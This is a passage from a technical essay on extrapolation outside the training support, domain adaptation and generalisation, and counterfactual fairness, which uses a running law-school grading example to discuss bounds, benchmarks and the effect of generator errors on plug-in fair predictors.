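The right answer for a score of 2.3 may not be 13.47. The formula assumes that the background factor U is x − 1, which would be 1.3, but nobody's U exceeds 1. Pfister and Bühlmann note that a causal model can define outcomes beyond the support through interventions, but several interventions are possible here. Raising this person's score to 2.3 while leaving U at 0.8 gives an expected outcome of 12.97. Raising everyone's score in group 1 to 2.3 while leaving each person's U unchanged gives an average of 12.67.

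A modeller can test the continuations by holding back the cases nearest the edge. When fitted to scores up to 1.8, the flat tail predicts 6.63 for a score of 2 and the straight line predicts 8.78, while the correct value is 9. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* reports 300 simulated trials of this method with the sine function. The method chose periodic features every time, while ordinary cross-validation chose them in 81% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. The method depends on the pattern near the edge continuing beyond it, which the held-back cases cannot confirm.

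One could also train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) suggest in *Engression* that the variability of neural networks outside the support could serve as an estimate of uncertainty. But Rocha and colleagues found groups of networks that made confident but wrong predictions on inputs far from the data. Models of the same type can extrapolate in the same way. For example, ten random forests would all predict about 9 for a score of 2.3. Comparing models from different families is more informative, though they can also agree by accident.

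### Assumptions that guarantee extrapolation

Predictions outside the support can be reliable if the modeller assumes something that links the function's values there to its values inside. The simplest assumption is that the function has a particular form. For example, if the outcome is known to be a cubic function of the score, the data between 1 and 2 determine the whole curve.

Pfister and Bühlmann make a weaker assumption about the function's derivatives (its slope and the slope's successive rates of change). The user chooses an order and assumes that the derivative of that order always stays within the range it takes on the support. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the function's value at each new point. The bounds coincide where there are data and can widen with distance from the data. The bounds for the running example are as follows.

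| Derivative assumed to stay within its observed range | Observed range between 1 and 2 | Bounds at 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First (slope) | 4 to 13 | 10.2 to 12.9 |
| Second | 6 to 12 | 13.17 to 13.44 |
| Third | always 6 | 13.47 |

The first two intervals miss the formula's value of 13.47 because the slope and the second derivative both keep rising above 2. The second interval is much narrower than the first but also wrong, so a narrow interval does not show that the assumption holds. All three rows rule out the flat tail.

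Shen and Meinshausen use information in the noise. They contrast two models:

Noise after the function: Y = g(X) + η

Noise before the function: Y = g(X + η)

In the second model, a person with a score of 2 and noise of 0.3 has the outcome g(2.3). The outcomes of people near the edge therefore contain information about the function beyond it. A method that fits only the average outcome discards this information, so their method, engression, fits the whole distribution of outcomes at each input. It trains a network g(x, e) that takes random noise e as a second input, and minimises

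E|Y − g(X, e)| − ½ E|g(X, e) − g(X, e′)|,

where e and e′ are independent draws. The first term rewards outputs close to the real outcome, and the second prevents them from all collapsing to one value.

Engression's guarantee assumes that the noise is added to the input, before the function is applied, and that the function is smooth, nonlinear, and always rising or always falling. If the noise is symmetric and stays between −η_max and η_max, engression recovers the function up to a distance η_max beyond the edge of the data. A larger η_max therefore allows further extrapolation. If the noise is added to the function's output instead, the other assumptions give no guarantee at any distance beyond the data.

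In a test with air-quality data, Shen and Meinshausen predicted one pollutant from another and trained only on the lowest quarter of readings. Engression predicted well some way beyond that range before it began to diverge. Ordinary regression with the same network architectures gave widely scattered predictions as soon as the inputs left the training range.

Engression would not have this guarantee in the running example, where the noise enters after the function. An analyst could see the problem in the data, because noise that enters before the function should make outcomes spread out more where the curve is steeper, but here the spread is the same at every score. Shen and Meinshausen studied this kind of violation in a small quadratic example with only two training inputs, and engression fell back on roughly a straight line, which is a sensible default but not the correct curve.

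*ANGLE* (2026) extends engression to outcomes measured as angles and relies on analytic functions. If two analytic functions agree exactly on an interval, they agree everywhere on a connected domain that contains it. But analytic functions that agree only approximately on an interval can diverge outside it, as the sine function and the ninth-degree polynomial do outside the window.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, show when a small error inside the training range does remain small outside it. They assume that the function is holomorphic, which roughly means that it extends smoothly to complex-valued inputs. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in every variable, and test inputs may lie up to ω times as far from the centre. For each variable i, a number bᵢ measures how irregular the function is in that variable, and ε sets a total budget. The bᵢ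 must decline fast enough from one variable to the next. If ω is the same for every variable, they must also satisfy

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · Σ bᵢ < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

Apart from noise, the error outside the range then shrinks with the number of training cases m at the rate (m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p). The constant p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives a faster rate but a stricter condition. With p = ½, ten times as much data reduces the error roughly tenfold, ignoring the logarithm. The condition becomes stricter quickly with distance. For ω = 1.1, the sum of the bᵢ must be below 0.36ε. For a score of 2.3, which is 1.6 times as far from the middle of the range as the edge is (ω = 1.6), the sum must be below 0.045ε.

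Under these conditions, ERM predicts well outside the support because the model class excludes functions that fit the data but are inaccurate elsewhere. The class can depend on how far the modeller wants to extrapolate. The result covers certain polynomials and networks that reproduce them, but not an arbitrary network with low training error. In one of the paper's experiments, however, a standard network trained on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing also became more accurate outside the training range as the training data grew.

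Rocha and colleagues hold that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. The result of Adcock and colleagues suggests that this requirement is too strong, since a polynomial of the wrong form can approximate a holomorphic function as closely as one likes outside the training range. But holomorphic functions come mainly from physical equations. The assumption that the function is holomorphic would be hard to defend for law-school grades, where a rule such as a scholarship threshold can make outcomes jump.

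### Sparse regions and high dimensions

If the scores in group 1 followed a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as before, scores above 2.3 would be rare instead of impossible. About 0.28% of the group would have one. A sample of 100 people would usually include none of them, and a sample of 10,000 would include about 28.

Extreme-value theory is for rare cases of this kind. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review methods that fit a model to the largest observations and extend it to still larger ones. They define extrapolation relative to the available sample, so it can occur inside the support. One method converts the input and the outcome to a common scale, on which many different processes look alike in the extremes. For large inputs, the median outcome is then approximately

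a·x + b·x^β, with β at least 0 and below 1.

The method estimates a few constants from the most extreme data. The relative error stays under control up to a limit that depends on the sample size. The method assumes that the relationship between input and outcome settles into the form these constants describe in the tail. It also assumes that the new cases are rare but come from the same distribution as the old ones. A faulty generator violates the second assumption because its errors, not the process behind the real data, put cases in the tail.

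In high dimensions, rare cases can be hard to tell from impossible ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as extrapolation if the input lies outside the convex hull of the training data. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, nearly every new input does. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the training set must contain more than about 2^(d/2)/d points before a new one is likely to fall inside the hull. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

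Results on real data were similar. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 features that a pretrained network computes for each ImageNet photograph. With 10 features, 90% of the test photographs were inside the hull of the training set. This fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Because such networks classify new photographs well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of accuracy.

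This conclusion is right, but it doesn't mean that the kind of extrapolation in the running example is safe. The new points in the ball come from the same distribution as the training points, so they lie within the training support even when they fall outside the hull of the sample. The usual argument for ERM still applies to them, but not to a generated case with a score of 2.3.

Other measurements also make the hull result less alarming. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, lie outside the hull but fairly close to it, at a distance of about 27% of its diameter. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the networks' internal activity into the few dimensions that describe it, and most test cases then fell inside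 the hull. Even then, being inside the hull did not seem to determine accuracy.

For images or long records, a hull check would therefore flag almost every case, real or generated. Distance to real cases, which Gemou and colleagues used to measure local support, is more useful here. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* counts how many new cases lie farther from the training data than 95% of the training cases do. For one size class of ships, many cases exceeded that distance under the flexible feature set, which the study describes as thin support but not necessarily a complete absence of data.

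## What domain adaptation and domain generalisation offer

A predictor trained on real members of group 1 has to make predictions for generated ones. This is a domain adaptation problem, with the real members of group 1 as the labelled source and the generator's output as the unlabelled target.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that much later work relies on. It covers predictors that answer yes or no. Let H be the set of predictors the modeller is willing to consider. For every predictor h in H,

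ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the share of target cases that h gets wrong. The right side has three terms:

- The source error ε_S(h) is the share of source cases that h gets wrong. Labelled source data are enough to estimate it.
- The divergence d(S, T) compares how often two predictors in H disagree on the source and on the target. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of predictors. Unlabelled cases from both distributions are enough to estimate it.
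- The best joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single predictor in H achieves. Estimating it requires target labels.

To prove the bound, let h* be the predictor that achieves λ. On the source, h and h* disagree on at most a share ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of cases. On the target, that share can be larger by at most ½ d(S, T). The target error of h is at most the share of target cases on which h and h* disagree plus the target error of h*, which gives the bound.

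In the running example, suppose the predictor only predicts whether the expected outcome exceeds 3.875. For real members of group 1, the correct output is yes at scores above 1.5. Let H be the set of all rules that output yes above some cut-off. Two such rules disagree on the scores between their cut-offs, so the divergence compares the shares of real and generated cases in an interval. With the generator that adds 1.5, half the generated cases score above 2 and no real case does, so half the divergence is 0.5.

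The value of λ depends on what counts as the right answer for a generated case, even though the unlabelled data are the same either way. If the right answer is the one for the generated score itself, and the rule continues above 2, the cut-off of 1.5 is right for everybody and λ is 0. But a fairness method needs the answer for the person's true counterpart, whose score is 0.5 lower than the generated one. The right cut-off for generated scores is then 2, so no single cut-off suits both distributions, and λ is 0.5.

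| Generator | Half the divergence | Generated cases outside the support | λ, judged by the true counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1.04 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.04 |
| x + 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1.25 + x/2 (blurring) | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 − x (mirror image) | 0 | 0% | 1 |

For the mirror-image generator, both terms the analyst can measure are zero, but the rule that classifies real people perfectly misclassifies every counterpart. The blurring generator has a large divergence but keeps everyone on the correct side of the cut-off.

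In most applications, a modeller who worries about λ can collect some target labels. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on other people's email, whose new user marks a few messages by hand. They show how to combine the two kinds of data by minimising

α · (target error) + (1 − α) · (source error),

with α chosen according to the divergence and the sizes of the two samples.

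This remedy isn't available for generated cases. A law school can generate any number of male counterparts, but none of them will have a first-year grade. More generated cases make the estimate of the divergence more precise but provide no information about λ. The purpose also differs, because the spam filter has to handle the new user's email itself, while a generated applicant matters only as a substitute for the true counterpart. A predictor that adapts perfectly to the generator's output therefore also adapts to the generator's mistakes.

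### Importance weighting

The classical method of domain adaptation gives each source case a weight equal to the ratio of the two densities,

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

and then minimises the weighted training loss. Source cases that are common in the target count for more. If the distribution of outcomes given the features is the same in both populations, and the source covers the whole target, the weighted loss estimates the target loss correctly.

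The blurring generator meets the coverage condition. Its outputs are spread evenly between 1.25 and 1.75, so real cases in that range get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0. If the modeller can only fit a straight line, an ordinary fit to group 1 has a typical error of 0.29 at the generated scores, and the weighted fit has 0.08. A model flexible enough to learn x³ + x − 1 gains nothing from weighting, because that formula is the best prediction under any weights.

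With the generator that adds 1.5, real cases get a weight of 0 below 1.5 and 1 between 1.5 and 2. Half the generated cases lie above 2, where the weight is infinite but there are no real cases to apply it to. In practice, the method trains on the upper half of group 1 and leaves out the region above 2. The average weight over the real cases shows this gap, since it is 0.5 and would be 1 if the source covered the target.

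Thin coverage is also a problem. If the scores in group 1 were normally distributed with the same spread, every weight would be finite, but a few would be very large. After an overshoot of 0.5, a weighted sample of 1,000 real cases would carry about as much information as 50 unweighted ones.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, proved a bound that uses weights where they work and assumes the worst elsewhere. In simplified form, the target error is at most

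(weighted source error) + M · (target probability that the source fails to cover) + η,

where M is the largest possible loss. The term η measures information that a learned representation discards, and it is zero if the predictor uses the original features. For the cut-off rule, the uncovered share is 0.5 with the generator that adds 1.5 and 0 with the blurring generator, so this bound separates two generators that have the same divergence. But it assumes that the right answer depends only on the features, which is false if the right answer is the true counterpart's. It would therefore give the mirror-image generator a perfect score.

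### What no algorithm can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that might let an improved algorithm make better use of the unlabelled target cases: the divergence is small, λ is small, and only covariate shift occurs, meaning that the distribution of outcomes given the features stays the same.

In one pair of their examples, weighting succeeds in the first and fails in the second. With one choice of numbers, source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are labelled 1, except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which are labelled 0. Target cases lie between 0.9 and 1. Each permitted rule predicts 1 below some cut-off.

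| Training method | Cut-off chosen | Target error if target labels are all 1 | Target error if target labels are all 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the source | 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Importance weighting | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it has no basis for choosing a method. In this example, the target labels can contradict the source labels, which violates the covariate shift assumption. Requiring that assumption to hold might seem to solve the problem.

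Covariate shift can hold without restricting the target labels. Suppose all source cases fall on odd multiples of a tiny step and all target cases on even multiples. No input occurs in both, so any labelling of the target is compatible with covariate shift, even though the divergence between the two distributions, measured over intervals, is close to zero. Ben-David and colleagues use this construction to prove that covariate shift guarantees nothing when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ. For any algorithm and any amount of data, some labelling gives a target error of at least one half with probability at least one half. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for a guarantee, and covariate shift then adds nothing to it.

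Real outcomes rarely alternate between odd and even points, but generated scores above 2 create the same difficulty. Every continuation of the predictor beyond the support satisfies covariate shift, so assuming only covariate shift does not constrain the predictor there.

### Making source and target look alike

Many adaptation methods change the features to reduce the divergence. They train a network to turn each case into a representation that predicts the source labels well and has nearly the same distribution in source and target. A domain-adversarial network, for example, learns features that a second network cannot use to distinguish source cases from target cases.

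Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how this can go wrong. In their example, source cases lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½, and target cases lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "1 between −½ and 1½" labels every case in both populations correctly. If the representation adds 1 to the source cases and subtracts 1 from the target cases, both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the source label is 1 in the upper half and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any rule then mislabels each point in exactly one of the two populations, so source error and target error always add up to 1. The mirror-image generator has the same fault, and λ is 1 for the same reason.

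In an example by Johansson and colleagues, an algorithm must choose one of two features to predict a label, which is 1 when feature 2 is positive. The features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Either feature alone predicts the source labels perfectly and has the same distribution in both populations. The target error is zero with feature 2 and 100% with feature 1, but the data give no basis for choosing between them.

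Matching is certain to cause errors if the outcome is more common in one population than in the other. Suppose 10% of source cases and 50% of target cases have label 1. If the representation has the same distribution in both, the predictor must answer 1 equally often in both, so its two errors add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²,

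where d_Y and d_Z are the Jensen–Shannon distances between the two label distributions and between the two representation distributions. It applies when d_Y is at least d_Z. The bound is loose, as they acknowledge, and gives only about 7% in this example.

They also trained a domain-adversarial network on four pairs of digit datasets whose label frequencies differed. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. Someone with target labels could stop training at the peak.

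Johansson and colleagues produced a similar failure by removing some digits from the target. The source still covered the target, so ordinary training on the source was a good baseline, but the adversarial method got steadily worse as they removed more digits.

Matching helps with some shifts, even when the target lies wholly outside the source support. In a standard test, the source is plain black-and-white digits and the target is digits laid over colour photographs. Johansson and colleagues cite target accuracies above 55% for source-only training, above 80% with adaptation and above 95% with target labels. Matching works here because a suitable representation exists, since the shape of a digit determines its label whatever the background. We have no comparable reason to expect some part of the record to carry over when a college grade is above any in the data.

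### Unobserved outcomes as a target domain

Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2017) applied the adaptation argument to treatment effects. A model learns outcomes under treatment from treated patients and must predict them for untreated patients, so the treated patients are the source and the untreated patients are the target. In their bound, the error on unobserved outcomes is at most the error on observed outcomes plus a multiple of the distance between the two groups' representations. The bound has no λ term because they assume that the recorded features capture everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. They also require the representation to be invertible, and Johansson and colleagues point out that an invertible representation cannot improve the overlap between the groups.

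The bound is hard to apply to the law-school applicant. An untreated patient's counterfactual keeps the patient's real record and changes only the treatment, but the applicant's male counterpart has a different record, which a generator must supply. The bound has no term for the generator's error. One could instead treat the attribute as the treatment and leave the score unchanged, as in the test that changes only the recorded attribute. In the running example, the distance term would then compare scores between 0 and 1 with scores between 1 and 2, which do not overlap.

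### Training on several sources

Domain generalisation uses no target data, so it avoids adapting to the generator's mistakes. A modeller could treat each law school as a separate source and look for relationships that hold at all of them. Several sources can also widen the training support. If one school had members of group 1 with scores up to 2.5, its records would show how the outcome behaves above 2. If no school had such records, stability across schools would be evidence only about the range of scores that the schools share.

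Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a well-known method of this kind from 2019, seeks a representation for which the same predictor is best in every source. Two results from 2021 damaged the reputation of IRM and competing methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed and found that no method in it beat carefully tuned ERM by more than 1%. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded from a theoretical analysis that IRM and its alternatives bring no fundamental improvement over ERM. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) review this history in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* and add a 2025 result in which a better-tuned version of ERM outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

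Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on data that combine video, sound, text or vibration signals. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, using the same data splits and search for settings for each, and chose among the trained models by accuracy on the sources. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out target. The action-recognition rows use video, sound and optical flow together.

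| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 63.0% | 68.1% | 63.7% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 71.4% | 68.1% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 60.0% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which fits the sentiment results but understates those for motor faults, where the best method gained 8 points. It is hard to know in advance which method to use. The method with the best kitchen results, both for video with sound and for video with optical flow, came last on motor faults. The "best" column also overstates the advantage of specialised methods, since the winner is picked after the target results are known.

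*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with more than 410,000 runs. The task is to recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. In one test the target was a new dataset, and in the other it was a new position of the phone on the body. Napoli and Borin combined four network architectures, thirteen training objectives including ERM, five ways of initialising the network and four architectural configurations.

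Changing only the training objective rarely gave consistent gains over empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Of the single components, changes to the architecture gave the clearest gains. Combining components often worked better than using any of them alone, but the best combination depended on the network and the kind of shift.

Napoli and Borin also measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing which version of a network to keep without target labels. At the most complete level of combination, selection by source accuracy recovered 53% of the gain available from perfect selection for new datasets, and 26% for new positions. This matters a great deal for generated cases, because the modeller will always have to select by accuracy on real people, whereas a phone maker can eventually record a few people with the phone in the new position.

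A smaller study shows how little evidence one benchmark comparison can provide. In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, Gupta and Sethi (2026) tested a method that multiplies the features from each source by a learned number during training. They ran six versions on four image datasets, with four targets and four random seeds each, for 384 runs. The full method was less accurate than ERM on every dataset, by 0.8 to 3.0 points (1.61 on average). But with only four datasets, their exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, and correcting for two comparisons raised the p-value to 0.25, so they do not claim a difference.

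The study found that using a separate number for each source was no better in practice than using one shared number. The average difference was 0.13 points, within the study's margin of one point. A programming error also kept one intended part of the training loss at zero throughout. The study is therefore evidence against this implementation, but provides little evidence about the geometric idea behind it.

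### When the source of a case matters

In the image benchmarks, one predictor can be right for every source, because a dog has the same label in a photograph and a sketch. Zhu and colleagues study posterior drift, where the best answer for the same input differs between sources. For example, two people may judge the same sentence differently, but a predictor trained by ERM on the pooled data must give one answer for both. Domain-informed ERM gives the predictor the input and a description m of the source, such as the annotator's age, in both training and use.

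The gain from using domain descriptions has a proven minimum. Suppose that for every input and description, the most likely answer is more probable than the runner-up by at least γ, and that two descriptions drawn at random for the same input have different most likely answers with probability at least ε. Then the best domain-informed predictor has an error rate at least γε/2 lower than the best pooled one. With γ = 0.6 and ε = 0.4, the gain is at least 12 percentage points.

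They tested this on three tasks:

| Task | Description of the source | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment labels from annotators who often disagree | Annotator's demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Objects in four visual styles, large CLIP model | Name of the style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

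Specialised methods that ignored the profile at test time, including IRM, scored between 48% and 49% on the sentiment task. Some of the jump to 90.5% may come from profiles detailed enough to identify individual annotators. On Amazon, where all the test reviewers were new to the model, the gain was 1.2 points. There was no gain on the images, as the theory predicts for a flexible model when one predictor suits every source.

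This matters for fair prediction because a protected attribute can act as the description m. When the best prediction for a record depends on the attribute, leaving it out reduces accuracy. The running example loses no accuracy this way, because the groups' scores do not overlap and the group can therefore be inferred from the score. Adding the description would also not improve predictions for scores above 2, since no source contains them.

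### When the fair predictor is also the most accurate

So far, fairness and accuracy have been separate aims, and the fair law-school predictors of Kusner and colleagues were slightly less accurate than the ordinary ones. But they measured accuracy on data that may themselves be biased. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask how a counterfactually fair predictor performs in a target population without the bias. They consider three ways in which the training data can come to link the attribute A with the outcome Y:

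- Measurement error: the recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group. Race may affect whether the police record a crime, for instance, without affecting whether the person commits one.
- Selection on the label: both the outcome and the attribute affect who enters the data. Hospitals may have more laboratory results for people who are ill and for people who are better off.
- Selection on the predictors: the features and the attribute affect who enters the data, as when a bank has repayment records only for the people who chose to borrow from it.

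Anthis and Veitch prove that the fair predictor with the lowest expected loss on the biased data also has the lowest expected loss of any predictor, fair or not, in the population without selection. This holds for selection on the input variables, and for selection on the label if outcomes are equally common in the two populations. It holds because selection created the link between attribute and outcome, so a predictor that uses the link does well on the selected data but loses its advantage where the link is absent. They find no simple condition for measurement error, because the result depends on how the true outcomes turn into recorded ones.

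The theorem assumes that the association between attribute and outcome is purely spurious, meaning that changing the attribute would not change the outcome. The running example violates this assumption, because moving someone from group 0 to group 1 raises the outcome by 3.5 on average. The most accurate fair predictor in that example gives each person the average of the best predictions for the two groups, so it differs from the best prediction by 1.75 on average. That loss would remain in any population with the same equations and equal groups. The law-school data probably violate the assumption too, since Kusner and colleagues believed that society's treatment of race and sex affects first-year grades themselves.

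Anthis and Veitch tested the theory on the Adult income data, adding an artificial attribute and each kind of bias in turn. Their fair predictor averages two predictions for the same record, one with the attribute set to 0 and one with it set to 1, weighted by group frequency. Unlike plug-in counterfactual fairness, it keeps the other features unchanged and needs no generator. The predictor is fair only under the purely spurious assumption.

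| Bias in the training data | Ordinary predictor, biased data | Fair predictor, biased data | Ordinary predictor, unbiased target | Fair predictor, unbiased target | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

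With selection on the label, the fair predictor was less accurate than the ordinary predictor on the biased data but about one point more accurate on the target, where it matched a predictor trained on the target. With measurement error, it also beat the ordinary predictor on the target but stayed almost 5 points below the best achievable accuracy. With selection on the predictors, the two were practically equal on both the biased data and the target. The gains are modest, but they show that a loss of accuracy measured on biased data can be misleading.

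### Fairness tests that need no counterfactuals

Anthis and Veitch also connect counterfactual fairness to measures that an analyst can compute from real records. Under their assumptions, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies the group measure that matches the bias:

| Bias | Matching group measure |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Demographic parity: both groups receive positive predictions equally often |
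| Selection on the label | Equalised odds: the same holds among people with the same outcome |
| Selection on the predictors | Calibration: people with the same prediction have the same outcome rate in both groups |

This equivalence does not hold generally, so an auditor cannot always replace a generator with group measures. Group measures compare distributions, while the mirror-image problem concerns individuals. For example, a predictor that uses only x − a has the same distribution of predictions in both groups under both the shift model and the mirror model, but it is counterfactually fair only under the shift model.

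In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor counterfactually invariant if its output would stay the same under any change to an attribute Z that should not matter. Counterfactual fairness is the special case where Z is a protected attribute. They prove that such a predictor must satisfy a group condition that depends on the causal structure, but stress that satisfying the condition does not prove invariance.

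They then add a penalty to the training loss for violating the condition, and test it on Amazon reviews, with Z as the sentiment of the text. In one task, the model predicts whether readers found a review helpful. The text influences the readers' votes, so the penalty should apply to differences in predictions between positive and negative reviews. In the other task, the model predicts whether the product is in the clothing category. The category influences the text, so the penalty should apply only to differences between positive and negative reviews of the same category.

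Swapping positive and negative adjectives in the reviews tested whether predictions were invariant. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks. In the clothing task, the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive.

The matching penalty also reduced the loss of accuracy when the population changed. In the training data for the helpfulness task, only 30% of positive reviews were helpful and 30% of negative ones unhelpful. When both figures rose to 80% in the test data, the predictor without a penalty did worse than chance. Predictors with a strong enough matching penalty were much more accurate on the test data, but somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

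Veitch and colleagues prove that if two populations share the same causal relationships and the same overall frequency of outcomes, and differ only in the spurious link between Z and the outcome, then the best invariant predictor in one is also the best invariant predictor in the other. When the text influences the outcome, the result needs further conditions, including a purely spurious association. The result applies only to comparisons among invariant predictors. A predictor that isn't invariant can be better in every population if some feature is both affected by Z and useful for predicting the outcome. For instance, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, and readers may find the extra detail helpful wherever the review appears.

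This guarantee covers only populations in which the text, or the test score, still arises from its causes in the same way, so it does not cover generated cases unless the generator is accurate. In the running example, a real member of group 1 with a background factor of 0.8 scores 1.8, but the faulty generator gives 2.3 for the same background factor. Its output therefore follows a different equation for the score.

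## How generator error and predictor error combine

Plug-in counterfactual fairness (PCF) averages a predictor's outputs for a real record and its generated counterfactual. If the generator is wrong, the predictor receives the wrong counterfactual. If that counterfactual also lies outside the training support, the predictor can make a second error that adds to the first or cancels part of it.

### Averaging a person with their counterpart

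Zhou and colleagues define the prediction for a person with features x and attribute a as

PCF(x, a) = p(a) · φ(x, a) + p(a′) · φ(G(x, a, a′), a′),

where φ is the trained predictor, G is the generator and p(a) is the share of the population with attribute a. The groups in the running example are equally large, so each output counts for half. For the person in group 0 with a score of 0.8, the best prediction is 1.31. For their true counterpart, who has a score of 1.8, it is 6.63. The fair prediction for both is therefore 3.97.

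With an exact generator, PCF is fair however inaccurate the predictor is. The generator maps each person to their true counterpart and that counterpart back to the person, so both get the average of the same two predictions.

The weights matter for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues prove that this weighted average is the most accurate of all fair predictions if φ is Bayes-optimal. They assume that the background factor U is independent of the attribute, and that the features and U determine each other within each group. Each value of U then belongs to exactly two records, one per group, and a fair predictor must return a single number c for both. The expected squared error for people with that U is

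p(0) · E[(Y − c)² | U, A = 0] + p(1) · E[(Y − c)² | U, A = 1].

This is smallest when c is the weighted mean of the two expected outcomes, which are the best predictions for the two records. No record belongs to two values of U, so one can choose c separately for each value. The same argument applies to yes-or-no outcomes with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities.

The weights are right only if U is independent of the attribute. In the remedial course, two thirds of the participants come from group 0, including everyone with a U of 0.8. The most accurate fair prediction for those with a U of 0.8 is 1.31, since no participant from group 1 has the same U and needs the same prediction. PCF with an exact generator gives 3.09. If the predictor stays flat above 1.5, where group 1's scores end, PCF gives 2.17. Both versions are perfectly fair because the generator is exact and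 only the predictor differs.

### The unavoidable cost of fairness

Write m₀(U) and m₁(U) for the expected outcomes of people with background factor U in groups 0 and 1. Even with an exact generator and the best possible predictor, perfect fairness raises the expected squared error by

σ_A² · E[(m₁(U) − m₀(U))²],

where σ_A² = p(0) · p(1) is the variance of the attribute. The formula follows from the weights. Averaging moves the prediction for a member of group 0 by p(1) times the gap between the groups, and the prediction for a member of group 1 by p(0) times the gap. Squaring these moves and weighting them by group size gives p(0)p(1)² + p(1)p(0)², which equals p(0)p(1).

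Zhou and colleagues also use a linear version of the running example:

X = U + A

Y = X + U + noise

The best predictor is 2x − a, and the gap between the groups is 1 for everyone. When the groups are the same size, the unavoidable increase in mean squared error is 0.25. In the running example, the gap is 3U² + 3U + 1 and the increase is 3.83, so the fair prediction typically differs from the best one by almost 2 points.

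For yes-or-no outcomes with cross-entropy loss, requiring fairness raises the lowest achievable loss by the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which measures how much information the attribute adds about the outcome once U is known. Every fair method has at least this much extra loss, so a modeller should compare a fair predictor's error with that of the best fair predictor, not that of ordinary ERM.

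### A bound on the damage from a wrong generator

Two quantities enter the bound on what a wrong generator can do. L is the Lipschitz constant of the best predictor, which means that moving the features by some distance changes the prediction by at most L times that distance. The other, ε, is the largest distance between any generated counterpart and the true one. Zhou and colleagues prove that PCF then satisfies

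TE ≤ L · ε

added risk ≤ σ_A² L² ε² + 2 σ_A² L ε · E|m₁(U) − m₀(U)|.

The added risk is the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable error of the best fair predictor. For cross-entropy, the second bound is L · ε, with L measured on the log-odds.

The first bound comes from comparing the predictions for a person and their true counterpart. Both are weighted averages over the same two people, but in each average one record is real and the other is generated. Each generated record is at most ε from the record it should match, so corresponding terms differ by at most L · ε before weighting. The weights add up to 1, so the two predictions also differ by at most L · ε. This holds for each person, so L · ε limits every individual gap as well as the average.

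In the linear case, L is 2. If no counterpart is off by more than 0.1, the total effect is at most 0.2 and the added risk at most 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. The actual values depend on the direction of the errors:

| Generator in the linear case | Total effect | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1.1 to group 0, subtracts 1.1 from group 1 | 0.2 | +0.11 |
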